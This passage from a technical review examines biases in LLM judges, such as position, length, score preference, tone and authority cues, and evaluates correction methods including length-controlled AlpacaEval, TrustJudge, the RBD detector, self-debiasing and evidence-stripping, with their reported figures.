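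### Several explanations, both orders and human review

Wang and colleagues, who reported the large order effects in ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, combined swapping with two other steps. The usual prompt asked for scores first and an explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not inform the scores. They reversed this, and sampled three explanations with scores. They then did the same with the answers swapped. If an answer $R$ receives scores $S_R^i$ in first place and $S_R'^{\,i}$ in second place, its final score is the average of all of them, with $k = 3$:

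$$CS_R = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^i + S_R'^{\,i}\right)$$

In the last step, human annotators review the 20% of items whose results vary most across the six runs. Each run gives a win, tie or loss for the first model, and the method measures the variation as the entropy of these results, $-\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is the share of runs with each result. Six identical results give 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each result give 1.10. This is an early adaptive method, because an item's verdicts determine whether a person reviews it.

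The test set was the 80 comparisons between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers labelled each one, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

| Method | GPT-4: agreement | Kappa | ChatGPT: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 0.24 | 44.4% | 0.06 |
| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | 0.29 | 52.6% | 0.23 |
| Explanation first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | 55.6% | 0.27 |
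| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| The same, with human review of 20% of items | 73.8% | 0.56 | 71.3% | 0.52 |
| Average single annotator | 71.7% | 0.54 | 71.7% | 0.54 |

The two rows with six samples differ only in swapping, which added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or between one and three of the 80 questions. Asking for the explanation first helped ChatGPT more, adding 8.2 points at no extra cost. Without any averaging over orders, sampling three explanations cut the share of ChatGPT's verdicts that changed with the order from 82.5% to 35.0%.

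Human review shows the largest gain, but the reviewers' majority vote was also the answer key, so every reviewed item automatically became correct. Reviewing 16 items raised GPT-4's total from 50 correct to 59, so nine of the 16 verdicts had been wrong. A random 16 would have included about six wrong verdicts. Entropy therefore helps find doubtful verdicts, but it can't reveal a bias that produces the same verdict every time. If the judge prefers the longer answer in all six runs, the entropy is zero and nobody reviews the item.

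### Removing the effect of length

For the same reason, swapping the order of answers doesn't reduce length bias, since a judge that prefers long answers prefers them in either position. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers, about half of them padded with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content, and tested how well different methods found the five best. Counting how often a judge picked each answer found 61% of the best answers, as did voting over both orders.

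The best-known correction for length is a regression that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard, AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The regression estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long.

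They treat the log-odds of a win as the sum of three effects: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is, and how hard the instruction is. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

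Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The $\tanh$ function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a difference of three gives 0.995. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of all three terms, so their win rates always add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

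The difficulty $\gamma_x$ comes from a joint fit over all models, and the other terms from a separate fit for each model. The correction then sets the two lengths equal. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the length term disappears:

$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For example, suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and its answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If $\phi$ is 1 and instruction difficulty has no effect, its raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76) \approx 59\%$ and its length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 40\%$.

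The correction made the leaderboard much harder to manipulate with a prompt. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This was the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of in 2024, though the improvement fell just short of conventional significance ($p = 0.07$). The correlation compares rankings of whole models, so it does not show that the judge agreed with people on more individual pairs of answers.

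The regression can be gamed. The researchers took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

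### When length carries quality

The main objection is that a longer answer may deserve to win. AlpacaEval's makers originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot settle how much of the preference is bias. Give every answer $i$ its own quality $\theta_i$ and length $x_i$, and let $c$ be the judge's liking for length and $\kappa$ its liking for the first slot. The log-odds that answer $a$, shown first, beats answer $b$ are

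$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

Adding $\delta x_i$ to every answer's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, because the two changes cancel. A judge with a strong length bias would therefore produce the same data as a judge that correctly recognizes longer answers as better. More data doesn't help, and in 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the comparisons contained no information about $c$ even when the researchers collected 26 times as many. The position effect $\kappa$ can be estimated, however, because the same two answers appear in both orders.

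AlpacaEval's regression avoids this problem by assigning quality to models instead of single answers, so it can compare one model's longer answers with its shorter ones. However, it assumes that, after accounting for the difficulty of the instruction, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If a model writes more when it has more to contribute, the regression over-corrects by removing some real quality.

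On human-labelled data, these corrections have improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. On a subset of LLMBar made up of pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive, correcting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, agreement fell from 94% to 93%. Xu and colleagues used the labels to fit this correction, an advantage that AlpacaEval's regression does not have. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to have higher ratings. Correcting for length without using those ratings reduced the proportion of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

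One way to separate length from quality is to have the judge compare a terse and an elaborated version of the same content. Quality then cancels out, so the verdicts measure $c$ directly. In such a test, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version every time, yet it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. The judge seems to favor answers that look substantial, which a character count captures poorly. Length control also doesn't correct for biases related to tone, formatting or self-preference. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms for these, but each term would require assuming that its feature is unrelated to quality.

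### Correcting a liking for certain numbers

In pointwise judging, a judge may favour particular scores whatever it reads. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this by asking the judge for random numbers. They take ten differently worded requests for a random integer within the scoring range and average the probabilities that the model gives to each number $y$. If the model had no favourites, all numbers would be equally likely. The correction compares the measured distribution $P_{\text{random}}$ with this uniform distribution $U$:

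$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

When the model judges a real text, the method adds $\lambda B(y)$ to each score's logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability. It then converts the adjusted logits into probabilities and uses them as weights to average the scores. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale produces 5 in 40% of random draws instead of 20%. The correction halves the weight of 5 relative to an unbiased score when $\lambda = 1$, and multiplies it by 0.71 when $\lambda = 0.5$.

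The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Prometheus 2 and Mistral. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores on four tasks. One version of the method puts the judging instructions before the request for a random number, in case the numbers the model tends to pick depend on the task. The older method in the second row measures this tendency by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A".

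| Method | Helpfulness of answers | Coherence of summaries | Sentence similarity | Sentence relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.130 | 0.344 | 0.619 | 0.563 |
| Empty input | 0.156 | 0.368 | 0.681 | 0.628 |
| Random numbers | 0.144 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.581 |
| Random numbers with task instructions | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.715 | 0.617 |

The version with task instructions improved on the uncorrected judge on average in all four tasks, but it beat the empty-input method in only two. Its largest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Without Llama, the average gain on that task falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

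The method assumes that a model overuses the same numbers when it judges as when it picks numbers at random. This assumption failed for helpfulness, the task closest to ordinary LLM judging. Most of the judges gave too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. They had not overused 3 in the random draws, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

The method also needs some human scores, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ on a labelled development set. The best value on that set did not always carry over to the test set. When they searched for $\lambda$ up to 10 instead of 1, the correlation for summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314. Since $B(y)$ is the same for every text, the correction cannot counter a judge's bias toward long or well-formatted texts.

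Judges can also favour a score because of its position in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often and Gemma-3-27B the fifth. Varying the order so that every score appeared equally often in every position removed the bias, but it improved correlation with human ratings only for strongly biased judges.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

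Recording only a judge's most likely score discards the probability it gave to other scores. In an example from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), the judge gives a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The usual method records 3, while TrustJudge records the expected value, 3.38. It also has the judge score on a 100-point scale and converts the result back to the original range. The method is meant to reduce contradictions between scores and pairwise verdicts, many of which arise when two answers of different quality receive the same whole number.

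For pairwise judging, TrustJudge replaces the rule that calls a tie when the judge picks different winners in the two orders. It takes the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss in each order, adds the two probabilities for each result, and picks the result with the largest sum. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of winning in one order and 45% in the other, with no chance of a tie, A wins by 125 to 75, whereas the old rule would call a tie.

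Wang, Song and colleagues tested this on answers to questions from MT-Bench and the harder Arena-Hard. In the table, the conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which scores contradict pairwise verdicts, the opposite of cross-mode consistency. Non-transitivity is the share of four-answer sets with circular or otherwise inconsistent verdicts. Agreement is measured against human-checked labels for the pairs.

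| Judge | Conflict ratio | Non-transitivity | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Agreement rose much less than consistency, especially for the two stronger judges. Much of the fall in non-transitivity comes from having fewer ties. Transitivity requires that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A also ties with C. The old rule often violated this because it turned every disagreement into a tie. Having fewer ties also raises agreement directly, since a tie counts as wrong whenever the label has a winner. Random tie-breaking would get some of those pairs right too, so measuring how much the probabilities contribute would require a comparison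 with it.

Both parts of the scoring method reduce contradictions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the expected value alone cut the conflict ratio from 23.3% to 17.1%, the 100-point scale alone cut it to 17.9%, and the two together cut it to 14.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the finer scale helped more than the expected value. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually beats taking the most likely score, but in its tests the best scoring range varied with the judge and the dataset.

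TrustJudge needs access to the judge's token probabilities and relies on them to reflect real degrees of preference. It doesn't correct a bias that affects scores and comparisons alike, because a judge that favours long answers in both can be perfectly consistent. The same problem limits FairJudge, which trains a judge to make its scores and pairwise verdicts agree.

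## Can a second look find and undo a biased verdict?

Averaging can't correct a judge that prefers long answers in both orders and on every scale. Another approach is to check each verdict for bias and have the judge reconsider the suspicious ones. The checker can be a separate model trained for the task, or the judge itself. An alternative that takes less compute is to warn the judge about a particular bias before it decides.

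### How the Reasoning-based Bias Detector works

Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a separate checker, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD). They first built a 500-item test set for each of four biases, with a clean and a biased version of every item.

| Bias | Source of the questions | What changes in the biased version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | GSM8K (school mathematics) | The correct answer loses its working and keeps only the final number |
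| Position | Chatbot Arena | The two answers trade places |
| Majority opinion | Chatbot Arena | The prompt adds that 90% of people prefer the worse answer |
| Tone | ScienceQA (multiple-choice science) | The correct option sounds sad or frustrated, the wrong ones happy or enthusiastic |

As with the Bias Sensitivity Rate, a verdict counts as biased if the judge was right on the clean version and wrong on the biased one. Biased verdicts get the label "yes", and all others get "no". The detector must predict the label from the biased version alone.

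To create training examples, the researchers collected verdicts from four judges, one for each bias, and passed them to a "teacher", a model that reasons at length before it answers. The teacher was given the item, the verdict, the judge's name and the bias to look for. It wrote an analysis that compared the answers, considered how easily such a judge might be misled, and ended in "yes" or "no". The researchers kept only the analyses whose conclusion matched the label, about 1,670 in total, and four in five of these ended in "no". They then fine-tuned open reasoning models of 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to write the same analyses.

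In use, a "no" leaves the verdict as it is, and a "yes" returns it to the judge with the analysis for another decision.

Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on 500 verdicts, half of them biased. The 8-billion-parameter version, RBD-8B, labelled 81.8% correctly, up from 51.8% before training. It detected 78% of the biased verdicts and wrongly flagged about 14% of the unbiased ones. The 14B version was only slightly more accurate, at 82.8%. The smallest version detected 42% of the biased verdicts.

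False alarms become a bigger problem when biased verdicts are rare. The majority-opinion cue, for example, misled the judges on 12.5% of items. If RBD-8B's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 98 of 1,000 verdicts given with this cue and wrongly flag about 126. A false alarm does no harm if the judge keeps its verdict, and the researchers found that larger judges such as GPT-4o did so more often.

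### Results with eight judges

The table gives results with RBD-8B for eight judges from 2024. Three columns show accuracy on the biased items. For position, the researchers counted the pairs that a judge got right in both orders. This is stricter than swap consistency, which also counts pairs that the judge got wrong both times.

| Judge | Length | Majority opinion | Tone | Right in both orders |
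|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% → 91.2% | 51.8% → 58.8% | 82.4% → 85.2% | 54.4% → 61.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% → 85.4% | 50.2% → 63.4% | 70.5% → 83.3% | 59.2% → 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% → 96.4% | 55.8% → 67.0% | 81.4% → 87.2% | 52.4% → 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% → 87.0% | 59.6% → 68.8% | 69.5% → 83.0% | 59.8% → 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% → 93.4% | 54.2% → 62.2% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 54.2% → 62.6% |
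| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% → 92.0% | 34.6% → 54.0% | 64.4% → 86.6% | 34.6% → 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% → 94.0% | 65.6% → 71.0% | 86.1% → 90.0% | 53.4% → 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.9% → 93.7% | 66.3% → 71.9% | 87.4% → 89.9% | 55.8% → 66.4% |
| Average gain (points) | 37.2 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Simply warning Llama 3.1 70B that longer answers are not necessarily better helped much less, raising its accuracy on the length set only from 56.2% to 57.6%.

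Yang and colleagues tested whether the detector had learned only about mathematics by building a set of factual questions with short correct answers and long wrong ones. One wrong answer gives a bridge's main use as generating electricity and describes the pressure sensors in the road. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.6% with RBD-8B and to 88.2% with the 14B detector. The 8.4-point gain with RBD-8B was far smaller than the 64-point gain on mathematics, though Haiku also started much higher on the factual questions.

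On outside benchmarks, the gains depended heavily on the detector's size. In tests of length and majority-opinion bias on LLMBar and JudgeBench, RBD-8B raised the judges' average accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.1 points, while the 14B version raised it by 4.6 to 11.1. RBD-8B also made some judges worse. For example, Llama 3.1 405B fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on the JudgeBench length test. The two detectors had performed almost equally well on the researchers' own data, so those results were a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

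The detector writes about 470 tokens per item. On one H100 graphics processor, this took 6.6 seconds for a single item, or 1.5 seconds per item in batches of four with faster software. The researchers estimate the added cost at about $2.40 per thousand items with GPT-4o as the judge.

### Removing bias or answering the question?

The gain was largest in the length test, where the correct answer is only a number. A biased verdict is by definition a wrong one, so a detector that can solve the problem can find most of the biased verdicts without checking length. The detector's analysis then gives the judge the solution.

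The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this happened often. On the clean version, where both answers showed their working, it was right 47% of the time. Cutting the correct answer down to a number reduced its accuracy to 20%. With the detector, accuracy rose to 92%, though it should have returned to only about 47% if the detector had just undone that effect. Six of the eight judges did better on the biased items with RBD-8B than on the clean items without it.

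Yang and colleagues give an example in which the detector clearly solves the arithmetic problem. In the problem, Raymond is six years older than Samantha, who is 31, and he had a son at 23. The detector calculates that Raymond is 37, then subtracts 23 to find that the son was born 14 years ago. Its feedback to the judge marks the short answer, 14, as correct and the longer one as having a mistake in its equation.

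Comparing labels with full analyses supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4o was given only the detector's "yes" or "no", its accuracy on the length set rose from 71.6% to 76.4%. With the full analysis, it rose to 91.2%. On all four sets, the label alone produced at most a third of the full analysis's gain. The analysis may help partly by explaining the bias, but it also contains a second model's assessment of the answers. A worked solution alone can improve judging a great deal, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4. A fair control would give the judge the detector's solution without any mention of bias.

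The detector can help correct a verdict even when its own solution is wrong. In another example, a woman is in bed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., sleepwalks for 23 minutes and gets up 5 minutes early. The correct answer is 452 minutes. The detector calculated 498 and rejected both answers, but still concluded that the judge had followed the majority. The judge then switched to 452. The detector's finding of bias was enough to produce the right verdict because the judge had only one other answer to choose.

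The position test shows more clearly whether RBD helps a judge agree with people, since its questions come from a site where people vote on the answers. Average accuracy over the two orders rose by only 0.8 points across the eight judges. For GPT-4o it fell, from 66.5% to 65.3%, even though the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose. These figures imply that its swap consistency rose from about 76% to 91%. Many of its verdicts, though, became consistently wrong:

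| GPT-4o on the position set | Without RBD | With RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| Right in one order only | 24.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrong in both orders | 21.4% | 30.4% |

A judge that picks a different answer when the order changes is right once and wrong once. Making it consistent raises its agreement with humans only if it settles on the better answer in more than half of these cases, which GPT-4o did not do.

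The detector also cannot directly recognise position bias, because it sees the answers in only one order. It has to infer what the judge would have decided in the other order, mainly from which answer seems better. Information from inside the judge might help. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that detectors using a judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer, did substantially better than a GPT-4o-mini detector using only the answer's text. One simple activation-based detector scored 0.854, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike RBD, this approach needs access to the judge's internal workings.

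### Can the judge check itself?

If the written analysis accounts for most of the correction, a capable judge may be able to write its own. Yin and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. They used Yang and colleagues' four test sets and added three of their own, for authority, confidence and formatting, again with 500 items each. In one item from the authority set, the correct answer says that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The wrong answer says that "Sokolov et al." documented that the phone dies.

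The researchers compared RBD-8B with two other methods. In bias-aware prompting, the prompt describes one bias before the judge decides. For length bias, it states that a longer answer isn't necessarily more correct, that short answers shouldn't be penalised either, and that only the final result matters. In self-debiasing, the judge decides first, then reviews its verdict for signs of the named bias and writes out its reasoning. It then decides again using its first verdict and the review. RBD-8B used the same review prompt, so its test differs from self-debiasing only in which model writes the review.

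The table averages the three judges' results. It shows accuracy for every bias except position, where it shows swap consistency.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning beforehand | RBD-8B | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 85.9% |
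| Authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| Confidence | 94.7% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 97.1% |

Self-debiasing improved scores for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where swap consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Some of the improvements were tiny. Claude's score on confidence rose from 99.0% to 99.4%, a difference of two items out of 500. Results also varied a little between runs. Claude's self-debiasing score for position was 91.8% in the main experiment and 92.6% in a later one. Still, random variation alone would be unlikely to produce improvements in 20 of 21 combinations.

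Warnings were less reliable. They improved 13 combinations, left one unchanged and worsened seven, including all three that involved formatting. But they were the best method against false authority, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%.

RBD-8B did not transfer well. Across three judges and three new biases, it improved every judge's result on authority bias but lowered five of the nine results. It did worst on position bias, which it had been trained to detect. Swap consistency fell for all three judges, including from 83.7% to 60.4% for Gemma.

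False alarms could explain much of that fall. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and the detector has a 14% chance of wrongly flagging each verdict, independently of the other. It will flag exactly one of the two verdicts in $2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 \approx 24\%$ of such pairs. If the judge then reverses the flagged verdict, a consistent pair becomes inconsistent. Claude's smaller fall, from 87.4% to 82.0%, would make sense if it reversed flagged verdicts less often.

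Scores from the two studies are hard to compare. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.4% of the majority-opinion set, while the best judge in the earlier study scored 66.3%. Newer judges are better, but people's votes on open-ended answers are usually too inconsistent for any judge to match 95% of them, so the two studies may have used different items or labels.

### Why does self-critique work?

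A model might defend its own verdict. Yin and colleagues tested this by telling Claude either that the verdict was its own or that it came from another model, with everything else unchanged. Accuracy barely changed, differing by at most 0.8 percentage points on any bias.

They also tested whether the critic needs to be told which bias to look for. In one version, they asked Claude whether "any systematic bias" had affected the verdict. In another, they gave it definitions of all seven biases. On average, the general question gave a little over half the gain of a prompt that named the specific bias. It worked as well as the specific prompt for position and tone, but on length it raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% for the specific prompt. It gave no gain on majority opinion. The list of seven definitions did better on length and authority, but slightly lowered accuracy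 on majority opinion and formatting.

A warning beat self-critique most clearly on authority bias. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 items wrong. The warning corrected 62 of them (58.5%), and self-critique corrected 28 (26.4%). Judging by the overall scores, the warning also turned three right verdicts into wrong ones, and self-critique turned none.

A question about Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper on vaccines and autism shows why self-critique failed. Claude had to choose between a hesitant answer that there is no link between the two and an answer that Wakefield documented one. It chose the second. When it reviewed its verdict, it recognised that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that it had probably chosen the answer for its relevance, since the question asked what the paper had confirmed. It therefore found no bias and kept the wrong answer. In self-critique, the judge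 examines why it chose an answer, so it can keep a false one if it finds an innocent explanation for the choice. The warning instead tells the judge to focus on what is true.

These results seem to conflict with earlier findings by Huang and colleagues (2024), who argued that language models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Yin and colleagues reply that bias is different from faulty reasoning, because the judge already knows enough to decide fairly and only needs a reminder. The Wakefield example partly supports them, because Claude knew about the fraud.

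The gains in these experiments could have two other explanations. The standard prompt forbids the judge from explaining its choice, while self-debiasing has it reason in writing. Gemma's accuracy on the length set rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, but the set consists of mathematics problems, and Gemma may have worked through them more carefully the second time. The models could use their built-in reasoning throughout, which makes these explanations less certain. Testing a second pass with the prompt "check your answer" and no mention of bias would help separate the effect of extra reasoning from that of bias awareness.

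Naming the bias also gives the judge outside information. If every wrong answer in a test is the longer one, telling the judge to look for length bias strongly hints at where the mistake is. Claude's length result fits this explanation, since most of the gain disappeared when the prompt did not name the bias. Gains from self-debiasing with a hint are therefore compatible with the finding that models struggle to correct themselves without one.

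### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

This hint points to a flaw in both studies. In every test set except the one for position bias, the wrong answer always has the cue that biased judges favour. A judge could score 100% by rejecting whichever answer is longer, more cheerful or supposedly more popular. It would then appear perfectly debiased despite being badly biased in the opposite direction.

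The problem is easy to see in log-odds. Let $q$ be how strongly the judge prefers the correct answer on its merits, $b$ its liking for the cue, and $d$ the strength of the correction. The probability of a correct verdict is

$$\sigma(q - b + d) \text{ with the cue on the wrong answer,} \qquad \sigma(q + b - d) \text{ with the cue on the right one.}$$

The ideal correction sets $d = b$. With $q = 1$ and $b = 1$, the two probabilities change as follows:

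| Correction | Cue on the wrong answer | Cue on the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($d = 0$) | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| Ideal ($d = 1$) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Too strong ($d = 3$) | 95% | 27% | 61% |

The excessive correction would rank first in a test that puts the cue only on wrong answers, even though it makes the judge worse overall than no correction.

The authority set could not have revealed over-correction by self-critique. The correct answer never had the authoritative citation, so greater distrust of citations could only have raised the score. Yin and colleagues' finding that self-critique never turned a right verdict into a wrong one on this set is therefore not the evidence against over-correction that they take it to be.

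Some of Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a correction can do more than cancel the bias. The majority-opinion cue barely affected Llama 3.1 70B, which was right on 65.8% of clean items and 65.6% of biased ones. RBD-8B still raised the judge's accuracy to 71.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also ended up above their clean accuracy. Either the detector helped the judges compare the answers, or its warnings about the majority pushed them towards the less popular answer, which was always the correct one in this test.

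Yang and colleagues checked whether their detector relied on this pattern. They built one test set in which the longer answer was always right and another in which the majority was always right. A detector trained only to output labels failed badly, with zero accuracy on the length set, because it had learned to treat a choice of the longer answer as biased. The detector trained on full analyses remained accurate on both sets, which is good evidence that it relies on more than length or popularity. However, the researchers tested only the detector's labels and did not run the whole process on these sets to see whether the judges' final verdicts stayed right.

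### Direct tests of over-correction

A better test needs pairs in which the answer with the cue should win. *Judging the Judges* includes a related comparison of complete answers with cut-off versions. Five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so length alone does not explain their preferences on other pairs. A judge warned about length bias should still prefer the complete answer as often.

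Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested the side effects of warnings more directly by studying how citations, source labels and similar displays of evidence affect GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. When two answers had the same content but one had a citation block, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Under a strict instruction to ignore such features, all three called a tie every time, which is the right verdict for identical content.

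The next 100 pairs had a real difference in quality. In each pair, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the plain one gave all the evidence, while the cited one left out a step. For example, both might say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain answer explains how the group named in the source is connected to the Black Seminoles. Two people, working separately, both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

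The researchers tried five increasingly strict instructions, and added two open models. The table shows how often each judge chose the better, plain answer.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
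| Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| Put correctness first and use the quality of support only to break ties | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 43.0% |
| Call a tie if both conclusions are correct | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 52.0% |

Almost all the lost verdicts became ties. This is expected in the last row, where the instruction tells the judge to disregard missing evidence. The row above it matters more, because there Claude resisted citations but agreed with people less, even though the instruction still let better support decide the verdict. Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had called a tie on only about one in eight of those.

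The warning seems to have made some judges ignore useful evidence along with its presentation. This differs from the usual over-correction, because the better answer had no citation for the judge to penalise. A mild warning mostly avoided this problem. Zhao and colleagues also tested the judges on 100 pairs in which the cited answer was only slightly more generic than the plain one. With no warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of these comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. The mildest warning reduced all three rates to zero, with a loss of at most three points on the pairs with a clear difference in quality.

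Zhao and colleagues also included pairs in which the cited answer is right and the plain one is wrong. This directly tests for over-correction, and they report that the judges mostly remained accurate under stricter prompts. However, the detailed figures for these pairs are in a supplement, and the published breakdown, with accuracy of 93% to 98%, covers only pairs in which the plain answer was right. The wrong answers are also obviously wrong, such as "no" to a question whose answer is "yes", so $q$ in the formula above is large and even an excessive correction might not change the verdict. Over-correction would be more likely to appear when the cited answer is only moderately better.

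Another remedy is to remove the cue before judging. In Zhao and colleagues' version, a first call turns both answers into standard records of their conclusions, supporting facts, reasoning and missing evidence, without citations or source labels. A second call compares only the records. With this method, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the comparisons where strict warnings had produced ties. When the two answers had identical content, GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek still called a tie every time.

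The method costs five to six times as much as a single verdict, or about $20 per thousand comparisons with GPT-5.5. As with RBD, it is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the cue. The worse answers in this test differ from the better ones in lacking evidence. The first call has to list what evidence is missing, so it may decide the verdict before the second call begins.

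## Can judges correct one another without human labels?

Self-critique and bias detectors tend to work best when the bias is specified in advance, but comparing several judges doesn't require this. If one judge rates its own answers far higher than nine other judges do, the gap is visible without human labels or an explanation of its cause. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), by Zhang and colleagues, uses such gaps to correct each judge, mainly for self-preference.

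### Ratings from pairwise verdicts

In the Elo system, which UDA modifies, a model's rating changes according to how surprising each result was:

$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + K \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability of winning implied by the current ratings. It is 0.5 for two equally rated models, and in chess, a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91.

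$K$ sets how far one comparison can move a rating. When two ratings are equal, a win adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points at $K = 32$ and 4 points at $K = 8$. At $K = 32$, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for a win and drops 29 for a loss.

Each judge's verdicts produce a separate set of ratings. Under the ordinary rule, $K$ is the same for every verdict, so a verdict in favor of an answer that closely resembles the judge's own counts as much as any other.

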